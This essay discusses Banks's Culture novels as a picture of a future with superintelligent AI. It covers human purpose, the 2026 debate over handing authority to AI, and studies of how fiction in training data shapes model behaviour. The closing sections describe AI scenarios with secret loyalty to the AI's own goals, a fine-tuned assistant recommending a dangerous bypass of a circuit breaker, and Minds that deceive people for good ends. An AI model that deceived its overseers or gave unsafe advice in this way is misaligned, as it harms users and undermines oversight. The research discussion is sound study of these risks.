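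One reader of the blog replied that the Culture is less uniform than this makes it sound, since two groups in *Look to Windward* argue for centuries over a huge cable-car project. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) instead accepts that the Minds are in charge and argues that humans need something like them for protection from usurpers, because glory-seekers have always wrecked societies that suited everyone else. Thomas Hobbes defended absolute monarchs on similar grounds, and both arguments have the same weakness, which is that nothing protects people from the protector. A bad Mind would also be far harder to remove than a bad king.

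### Whether good works can give people a purpose

People might accept having no power if their lives were still worth living. *Consider Phlebas* says that the only desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, and that its good works among other civilisations are the "sole justification" for its people's comfortable lives. Yudkowsky thinks this fails, for reasons that come down to three premises:

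- The Minds don't need the humans.
- The humans need to be needed.
- Good works that a Mind could do better and faster can't fill that need.

He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who could have beaten the White Witch without the four children who are supposed to be the heroes. He also asks whether readers wouldn't prefer to have the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without any Minds to take over the role of main character.

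Some of Banks's readers dispute the claim that the Minds don't need humans. One of them appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. In another commenter's example, a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. The Mind gives up two gadgets for each widget it makes, while the human gives up only one, so the Mind gains slightly by leaving a widget to the human. But the matter in a human could go towards another Mind. Two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets between them, whereas a Mind and a human can make only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. The novels do include a handful of humans who make the right decision every time, and whom the Minds respect, but the other thirty trillion lack that ability.

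Banks agreed that humans need to feel useful. In the essay, he says that Contact lets them feel "vicariously useful", and so seems to be admitting that most of them do none of the work. Yudkowsky adds that relieving suffering can't give life a lasting meaning, because one day there would be no victims left. He argues that life in the Culture needs no further justification if it is good, and that the Culture should change it if it isn't. Banks saw the awkwardness, and told Roberts that the Culture at its worst is like the lady of the manor taking bread to the peasants, though he thought this was better than nothing.

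Yudkowsky doesn't want to ban minds greater than ours. He would let people grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that keeps their lives going well, and then decide what other minds to create. Designers could give any new human-level minds a different emotional makeup so that they wouldn't feel overshadowed, or keep superintelligences out of the places where ordinary people make their lives. He wants the first superintelligence to be unconscious if possible, since creating a conscious one is irreversible and might settle humanity's future without its consent.

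One commenter objected that, among six billion people, somebody will want to grow extremely fast and could then make everyone else superfluous, just as a Mind would. The unconscious superintelligence might not be a character in the story, but if it cured every disease, doctors would have as little to do as they would under a Mind. If it held back so that doctors could feel useful, patients would die. Yudkowsky could hardly want that, since he says that people who need rescuing should be rescued as fast as possible.

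### Doing what a machine does better

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that a task loses its meaning because an AI could do it better. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem much bothered by it. He might spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, and it doesn't matter to him that someone else is much faster. He expects people to go on spending years on difficult projects, and thinks that meaning comes mostly from relationships rather than economic work. Banks took a similar view of art, telling Roberts that people in the Culture create things because they enjoy it, even though they know almost any Mind could do better.

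This is convincing for cycling but less so for work that people do for its result. Patients need an average surgeon today because the best surgeon can't operate on everyone, but a Mind perhaps could. Discovery is another hard case. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, who was brought up to admire scientists, recalls in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* that he thought making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. He already sensed that geographical discovery was over. Once someone has reached the South Pole, nobody else can be first, and if machines make the remaining discoveries, people will only be able to understand them.

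Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the extreme case, a "solved world" in which machines can do practically everything better than people. Even leisure loses some of its point there, because someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead. Bostrom argues that much would remain, including pleasure, rich experience and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial goals, such as winning a game whose rules forbid outside help. Some purposes would come from their relationships. If a friend wants you at her wedding, for example, a Mind can't fulfil that wish by sending someone else.

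Bostrom's point about ties is the best reply to Yudkowsky, because it describes a way to be needed that doesn't depend on being good at anything. The novels partly support it. Jacobs describes an Orbital where anyone could have a perfect simulation of a concert, but people want seats so badly that they practically reinvent money, inviting people they can't stand to dinner in exchange. They want to be there in person, and no amount of wealth can fit everybody into one stadium. So the people of the Culture can probably find purposes of their own, even if they are small compared with running a civilisation.

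### Handing over decisions outside fiction

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make people's leverage over institutions the central issue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, even if no AI rebels and nobody intends harm. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in another, for instance if firms that hardly need human workers use their wealth to influence the law.

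The Culture looks like the end of this process. Its people supply almost nothing that the Minds need, so their votes count only as long as the Minds choose to honour them. People can be protected even when they aren't useful. Pensioners, for example, keep their votes and pensions after they stop working. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, whereas no Mind expects to become human.

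Some of the people building AI expect to be ruled by something like the Culture's Minds. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a big AI lab who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, and who preferred it to his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this outlook the "silent consensus". In a lecture covered by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good.

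The argument became public on 25 November 2026, when Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical. Mills linked this view to Amodei, who had said in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

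Mills also cited a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about an economy in which AI systems give people resources according to what the systems think makes sense to reward. Amodei offered this as one possibility among several and warned that all of them have "tons of possible problems".

Rival executives rejected the idea of a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk has long predicted that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors", which resembles Banks's joke about passengers.

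Amodei replied the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and saying that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since every AI company is automating increasingly complex work. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks.

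Amodei's distinction between delegation and government makes sense for a single task, since a self-driving car doesn't rule its passengers, but it is harder to maintain across a whole society. A Hub has no formal authority over anyone on its Orbital, but it runs the transport, the factories and the library and carries out the votes, which together give it most of the power there is. Delegation probably remains distinct from government only while people can take the tasks back, and that gets harder as they forget how to do them.

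Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman have since proposed a more direct safeguard. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI labs to agree to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes and to put protections in place before each increase. If the labs kept to such an agreement, they would have to settle which protections were enough for something like a Mind before building one.

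## How the Culture is cited as a good future with AI

Several of the people trying to build something like a Mind admire Banks's novels. Someone who holds up the Culture as a good future with AI could be making any of four claims:

- People can imagine a good life alongside superintelligence.
- Such a life is likely once superintelligence exists.
- We should copy the Culture's institutions, such as its lack of money and its open ballots.
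- The Culture's values tend to win against harsher ones.

A novelist can show that such a life is imaginable just by describing it well. The other claims need evidence from outside the story, because the novelist decides what happens in it. The 1994 essay would support them a little better, since it gives Banks's reasons for expecting anarchy in space and cooperative machines. But in their best-known remarks, his admirers in the AI industry cite a novel, the series or just his name.

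### Hassabis, Musk and the commonest answer

Educating Silicon's 2025 list of science fiction for people watching the arrival of AI calls the Culture "by far the most common answer" to what a good post-AI future looks like. That is one reader's impression, not a survey result. The blogger describes a future in which AIs make the big decisions and people are in some senses disempowered, but life is still pretty great. The blogger also notes that the list contains more dystopias than utopias, probably because utopias are boring to write about, so the Culture may be popular partly because it has few competitors.

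Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to claim only that a future like the Culture's is imaginable. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, by the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan (2026), cites his remarks in an April 2018 tweet calling the series brilliant, a 2020 episode of DeepMind's own podcast and a 2023 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. It quotes him calling the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI roughly as capable as people in every area. On DeepMind's podcast, he said the series showed how the universe would look after humanity had built AI.

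Banks dates the stories he had written by 1994 to between about 1300 and 2100 AD, and people from Earth had no part in founding the Culture, so strictly speaking it doesn't show humanity's future. Hassabis can still use it as an analogy, and he doesn't seem to treat it as a plan to follow. In a July 2026 post quoted by Reece (2026), he asked "what sorts of new economic models will be needed" in a post-scarcity world, and what values people would want to live by, which are questions that someone who wanted to copy the Culture would already have answers to.

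In June 2018, Elon Musk called himself "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks", and he has named SpaceX's drone ships after Culture starships. In July 2026, he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that AI would exceed human intelligence within five years, that humans would no longer be in charge within ten, and that "money won't matter in 2036" (Novak 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). He said people might still work as a hobby, as some now grow their own tomatoes, and suggested that everyone read Banks for a vision of this future.

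So Musk thinks something like the Culture is likely to arrive soon. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing in The Free Press the following month, said Musk had explicitly acknowledged that his ideas about AI's impact came directly from Banks. Coming from Banks doesn't make those ideas more probable. In the essay, Banks suggests that people may create sentient machines within a century of the invention of electronics, but he never says abundance would follow within a decade.

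### Amodei and *The Player of Games*

Dario Amodei makes the boldest claim at the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he argues that the Culture's values tend to win. He admits in a footnote that he is breaking his own rule against bringing in science fiction. In *The Player of Games*, a Culture citizen named Gurgeh visits the Empire of Azad, which chooses its leaders through a game so complex that people's play reflects their political and philosophical outlook, and he beats the Emperor at it. Amodei takes this to show that the Culture's values are "a winning strategy" even in a game designed by a ruthlessly competitive society.

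Gurgeh's victory is very weak evidence for Amodei's reading, because Banks invented the game and its outcome. HILOBROW's *SEMIOPUNK (22)* supports that reading to some extent, attributing Gurgeh's success to how the Culture formed his thinking. But Gurgeh is also one of the Culture's best players, so even if the game had really happened, skill could explain his victory as well as values could. Boucher and McAvan add that the Minds manipulated him into taking part, and that the Emperor dies when a Culture drone reflects a shot fired at Gurgeh. So even if the Culture's values helped it win, deception and much better technology did too.

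Azad is also unusually easy to topple. The philosopher Joseph Heath, who treats it as a thought experiment in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), observes that the game holds the whole empire together, so the Emperor's defeat brings down the entire social structure. Real autocracies don't depend on one contest, and a dictator who lost a game would still have an army.

Amodei also argues, independently of the plot, that people's basic intuitions about fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy are hard to dispute, and that they accumulate in a way that destructive impulses often don't. For example, most people agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and it is a short step from there to agreeing that everyone's children deserve the same protection. He calls the Culture's values "the sum of a million small decisions" of this kind, and thinks they at least tend to lead to the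 rule of law and democracy.

A small bias can add up. Suppose each decision has a 51 per cent chance of moving a society one step towards decency, and otherwise moves it one step back. After 10,000 independent decisions, the society has about a 98 per cent chance of having moved forward overall, and after a million it is practically certain to have done so. But this assumes that all the decisions count equally. If one decision outweighs all the others combined, the chance falls to 51 per cent.

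Powerful AI could give a few people's decisions that much weight, and Amodei worries about something similar. Earlier in his essay, he says he sees "no strong reason" to believe AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to improve health, because it can help both sides in a conflict and would be very useful for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer the benefits to countries that support the coalition. This may be sensible, but it means he doesn't expect good values to win by persuasion alone.

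### Heath's less flattering explanation

Heath agrees that the Culture wins, but thinks it does so because it is good at spreading. In the past, he argues, a culture usually spread because it supported institutions that made a society rich or strong, as in Rome and Han China. Most countries have now settled on markets and bureaucratic states, so their cultures differ less in how well they work. If machines solved the remaining practical problems, cultures would compete only on how well they spread, as chain letters do.

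The Culture's people have everything except a purpose, and intervening in other civilisations through Contact gives them one. The interventions favour whichever side shares the Culture's values, so they also produce more societies like the Culture. Heath compares the Culture to the Borg in *Star Trek*, who absorb every species they meet, except that Banks gets readers to sympathise with the Culture.

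If Heath is right, a culture can win because it spreads well, even if it isn't good. Amodei would then need some way to tell whether values spread because they are right or merely because they are catchy.

Two passages in the essay are hard to reconcile with Heath's claim, which he bases on the novels, that the Culture exists only to reproduce itself. In one, Banks says that Contact's methods are meant to avoid turning other civilisations into "miniature versions of the Culture", and that the Culture generally doesn't encourage immigration because it looks too much like disguised colonialism. In the other, he says that Contact is a very small part of the Culture, and no more typical of it than an army is of a peaceful state.

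Heath could reply that missionaries also believe they are only helping, and he does say that self-deception makes the Culture better at spreading. But if the Culture's denials support his theory as well as a confession would, it's hard to see what evidence could count against it. One reader commented that every society tries to reproduce itself, so the comparison with the Borg would fit any of them. Heath has given a good reason not to infer that the Culture is good from the fact that it wins, though he hasn't shown that it is bad.

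### Socialism and ownership

Other critics complain that the Culture's rich admirers ignore its politics. Tobias Carroll, in Literary Hub's *Elon Musk Just Doesn’t Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025), doubts that Musk has taken the right lessons from the books. Constance Grady of Vox, in *The tech billionaires are missing the point of their favorite sci-fi series* (2025), also names Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg as admirers. She calls Banks an odd choice for them because he was a socialist who hated the super-rich.

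When Beddoes told Musk that Banks was a socialist, Musk insisted that Banks wasn't. The essay makes this very hard to maintain. In it, Banks prefers planning to markets and suggests that people who put the market above every other value display "a kind of synthetic evil". Musk's phrase "utopian anarchist" fits the "anarchy without" in Banks's formula but leaves out the "socialism within".

The admirers also leave out that nobody owns the Minds, which are citizens with votes. In Banks's account, the ships and habitats that formed the Culture were escaping companies as well as states. A company that owned a superintelligence would therefore resemble the institutions the founders escaped more than it would resemble the Culture.

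An admirer could reply that you can like a society without sharing its inventor's politics. Raven does this in the new rereading of Banks, setting Banks's beliefs aside and treating the Culture as a world independent of him. Raven's liberal interpretation implies that left-wing fans and technology founders can both enjoy the Culture's personal freedom, since abundance there has removed most of their reasons to argue about property.

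But the argument returns when someone asks who will own the robots before plenty arrives. Beddoes asked Musk how everyone would get the high income he promised, and he said the Treasury should issue cheques. She asked where the revenue would come from and warned of inflation. He replied that output would grow so much that prices could fall even if the government printed money. That is possible. If the money supply doubled while output tripled, prices would fall by about a third, other things being equal. But the recipients would still depend on whoever decided how large the cheques were.

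The abundance is also uncertain. In a Free Press column, Ferguson asks whether the "great Artificial Intelligence Mania" will end in universal prosperity or in disaster, perhaps the kind of financial crisis that follows an investment boom. The Culture's abundance depends partly on invented physics. Its starships run on an "Energy Grid" between universes, and Banks admits he has no idea what it is. Robots could make most goods very cheap without such a grid, but energy, materials and land in popular places would still be limited.

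### Special Circumstances as an excuse

Boucher and McAvan's more serious accusation is that the novels appeal to AI executives partly because of Special Circumstances, which does wrong in secret so that good will come of it. They say the industry expects AI to cause job losses and social upheaval at first and abundance later, and that a simplistic reading of Banks makes the early harm seem acceptable for the sake of the later abundance. They connect this with longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future. If the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital lives, a figure they take from Bostrom, the roughly ten billion people alive in the near future count for one part in 10⁴⁸.

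If the future is worth that much, however, even a tiny increase in the risk of losing it would outweigh anything gained by reaching it ten years sooner.

Their evidence about the executives is also thin. It consists mostly of reading recommendations and names, such as Excession, which Musk chose for his family office. They don't quote any executive citing Special Circumstances to justify harming people. They also apply Banks's joke about passengers, pets and parasites to the whole Culture, though he made it about starships.

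They also misrepresent Amodei by summarizing him as saying that the Culture's values win because the Culture uses AI to cut short competition and violence. He says those values win because of the moral force of many small decisions, and that AI "simply offers an opportunity to get us there more quickly". His plan for a coalition with military superiority would have suited their argument better, since it involves using power now for the sake of a better future. But that plan differs from Special Circumstances, which depends on secrecy, because Amodei proposed it openly.

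Their warning is still reasonable, whether or not it describes these people. A company that excuses present harm by pointing to a future utopia can only promise that utopia, while Special Circumstances works for a society that has already ended poverty at home. Even so, Special Circumstances makes terrible mistakes, as in the Chelgrian war.

### An arrival without a route

The essay is also limited as a guide to the future in a more basic way, because it doesn't tell the full story of how the Culture formed. Near the end, Banks says this history was "a lot less easy and more troubled" than the Culture's later behaviour might suggest, and too complicated to relate there. He calls the early struggle with the old powers the most vulnerable point in the Culture's existence, when it is easiest to argue that things could have turned out quite differently. The new civilisation was also lucky, because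 "by a chance of timing" it found the galaxy around it relatively quiet.

Banks describes a society that already has benevolent Minds. He says little about how it came to have them, only that the Culture's AIs began cooperating with its humans around the time it moved into space. He skips the period that raises the hardest questions about superintelligence: who builds the first Minds, who controls them, how anyone checks their motives, and what happens to people whose work is no longer needed.

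Banks also describes the Culture as fundamentally rational, and says this may prevent our own species from ever achieving anything similar, since our history is "arguably, not encouraging". This objection doesn't undermine Hassabis's use of the Culture as a picture of a good future, because he can describe that future without showing how to reach it. It does undermine Musk's forecast, and it would undermine a plan to copy the Culture's institutions, which might work only because the Minds were already kind.

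### Stories as training data

Stories about good AI might help to bring it about. Language models learn from large amounts of text, including fiction about machines. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) describe a chatbot as playing a character, whose possible roles come from the stories in its training data. If people published more fiction about benevolent AI, developers would train later models on it, and those models might be more inclined to play benevolent characters. This idea is an example of hyperstition, a term for fictions that help to make themselves real.

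Shanahan and Singler also give a counter-argument. Uniform training data may produce a less capable model, and a model trained only on kind characters might even start behaving in the opposite way. A model trained on tricksters as well might be easier to steer towards kindness. Their paper draws on two long conversations that Shanahan had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which can't settle which kind of training data is better.

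For an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one version on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

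The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios and asked it to choose between a good action and a bad one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

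| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing the discussion of AI, and the benefit lasted after all four models were further trained as assistants in the same way. With a prompt encouraging good behaviour, the model trained on the good examples then chose badly 9 per cent of the time on the covered scenarios, against 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one after the further training, which slightly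 supports the case for including tricksters.

This is encouraging, but the models only picked between two written answers, and the documents weren't much like Banks's novels. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 good documents for each covered scenario, including research papers, news articles and passages of science fiction, and the documents explained why the AI had rejected the bad option. In an appendix, they report negative results for fiction about good AI. Their main result is therefore better evidence for giving models many worked examples of good decisions than for giving them utopian novels.

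Fiction can still give a model odd traits. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers further trained GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.6 on very short stories in which helpful characters shared an odd trait, such as talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something. They then checked whether the trait appeared in the models' ordinary conversations. In one example, a trained assistant gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but when the user became rude, it recommended bypassing the breaker.

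If models pick up habits from fictional characters, the Culture novels would be a mixed influence. The Minds are mostly kind, but they manipulate Gurgeh into playing a game that destroys an empire, and some trick the Affront into a war. A model that learned from the Minds might learn to care about people, but it might also learn that a good AI may deceive people when it thinks the cause is good enough.
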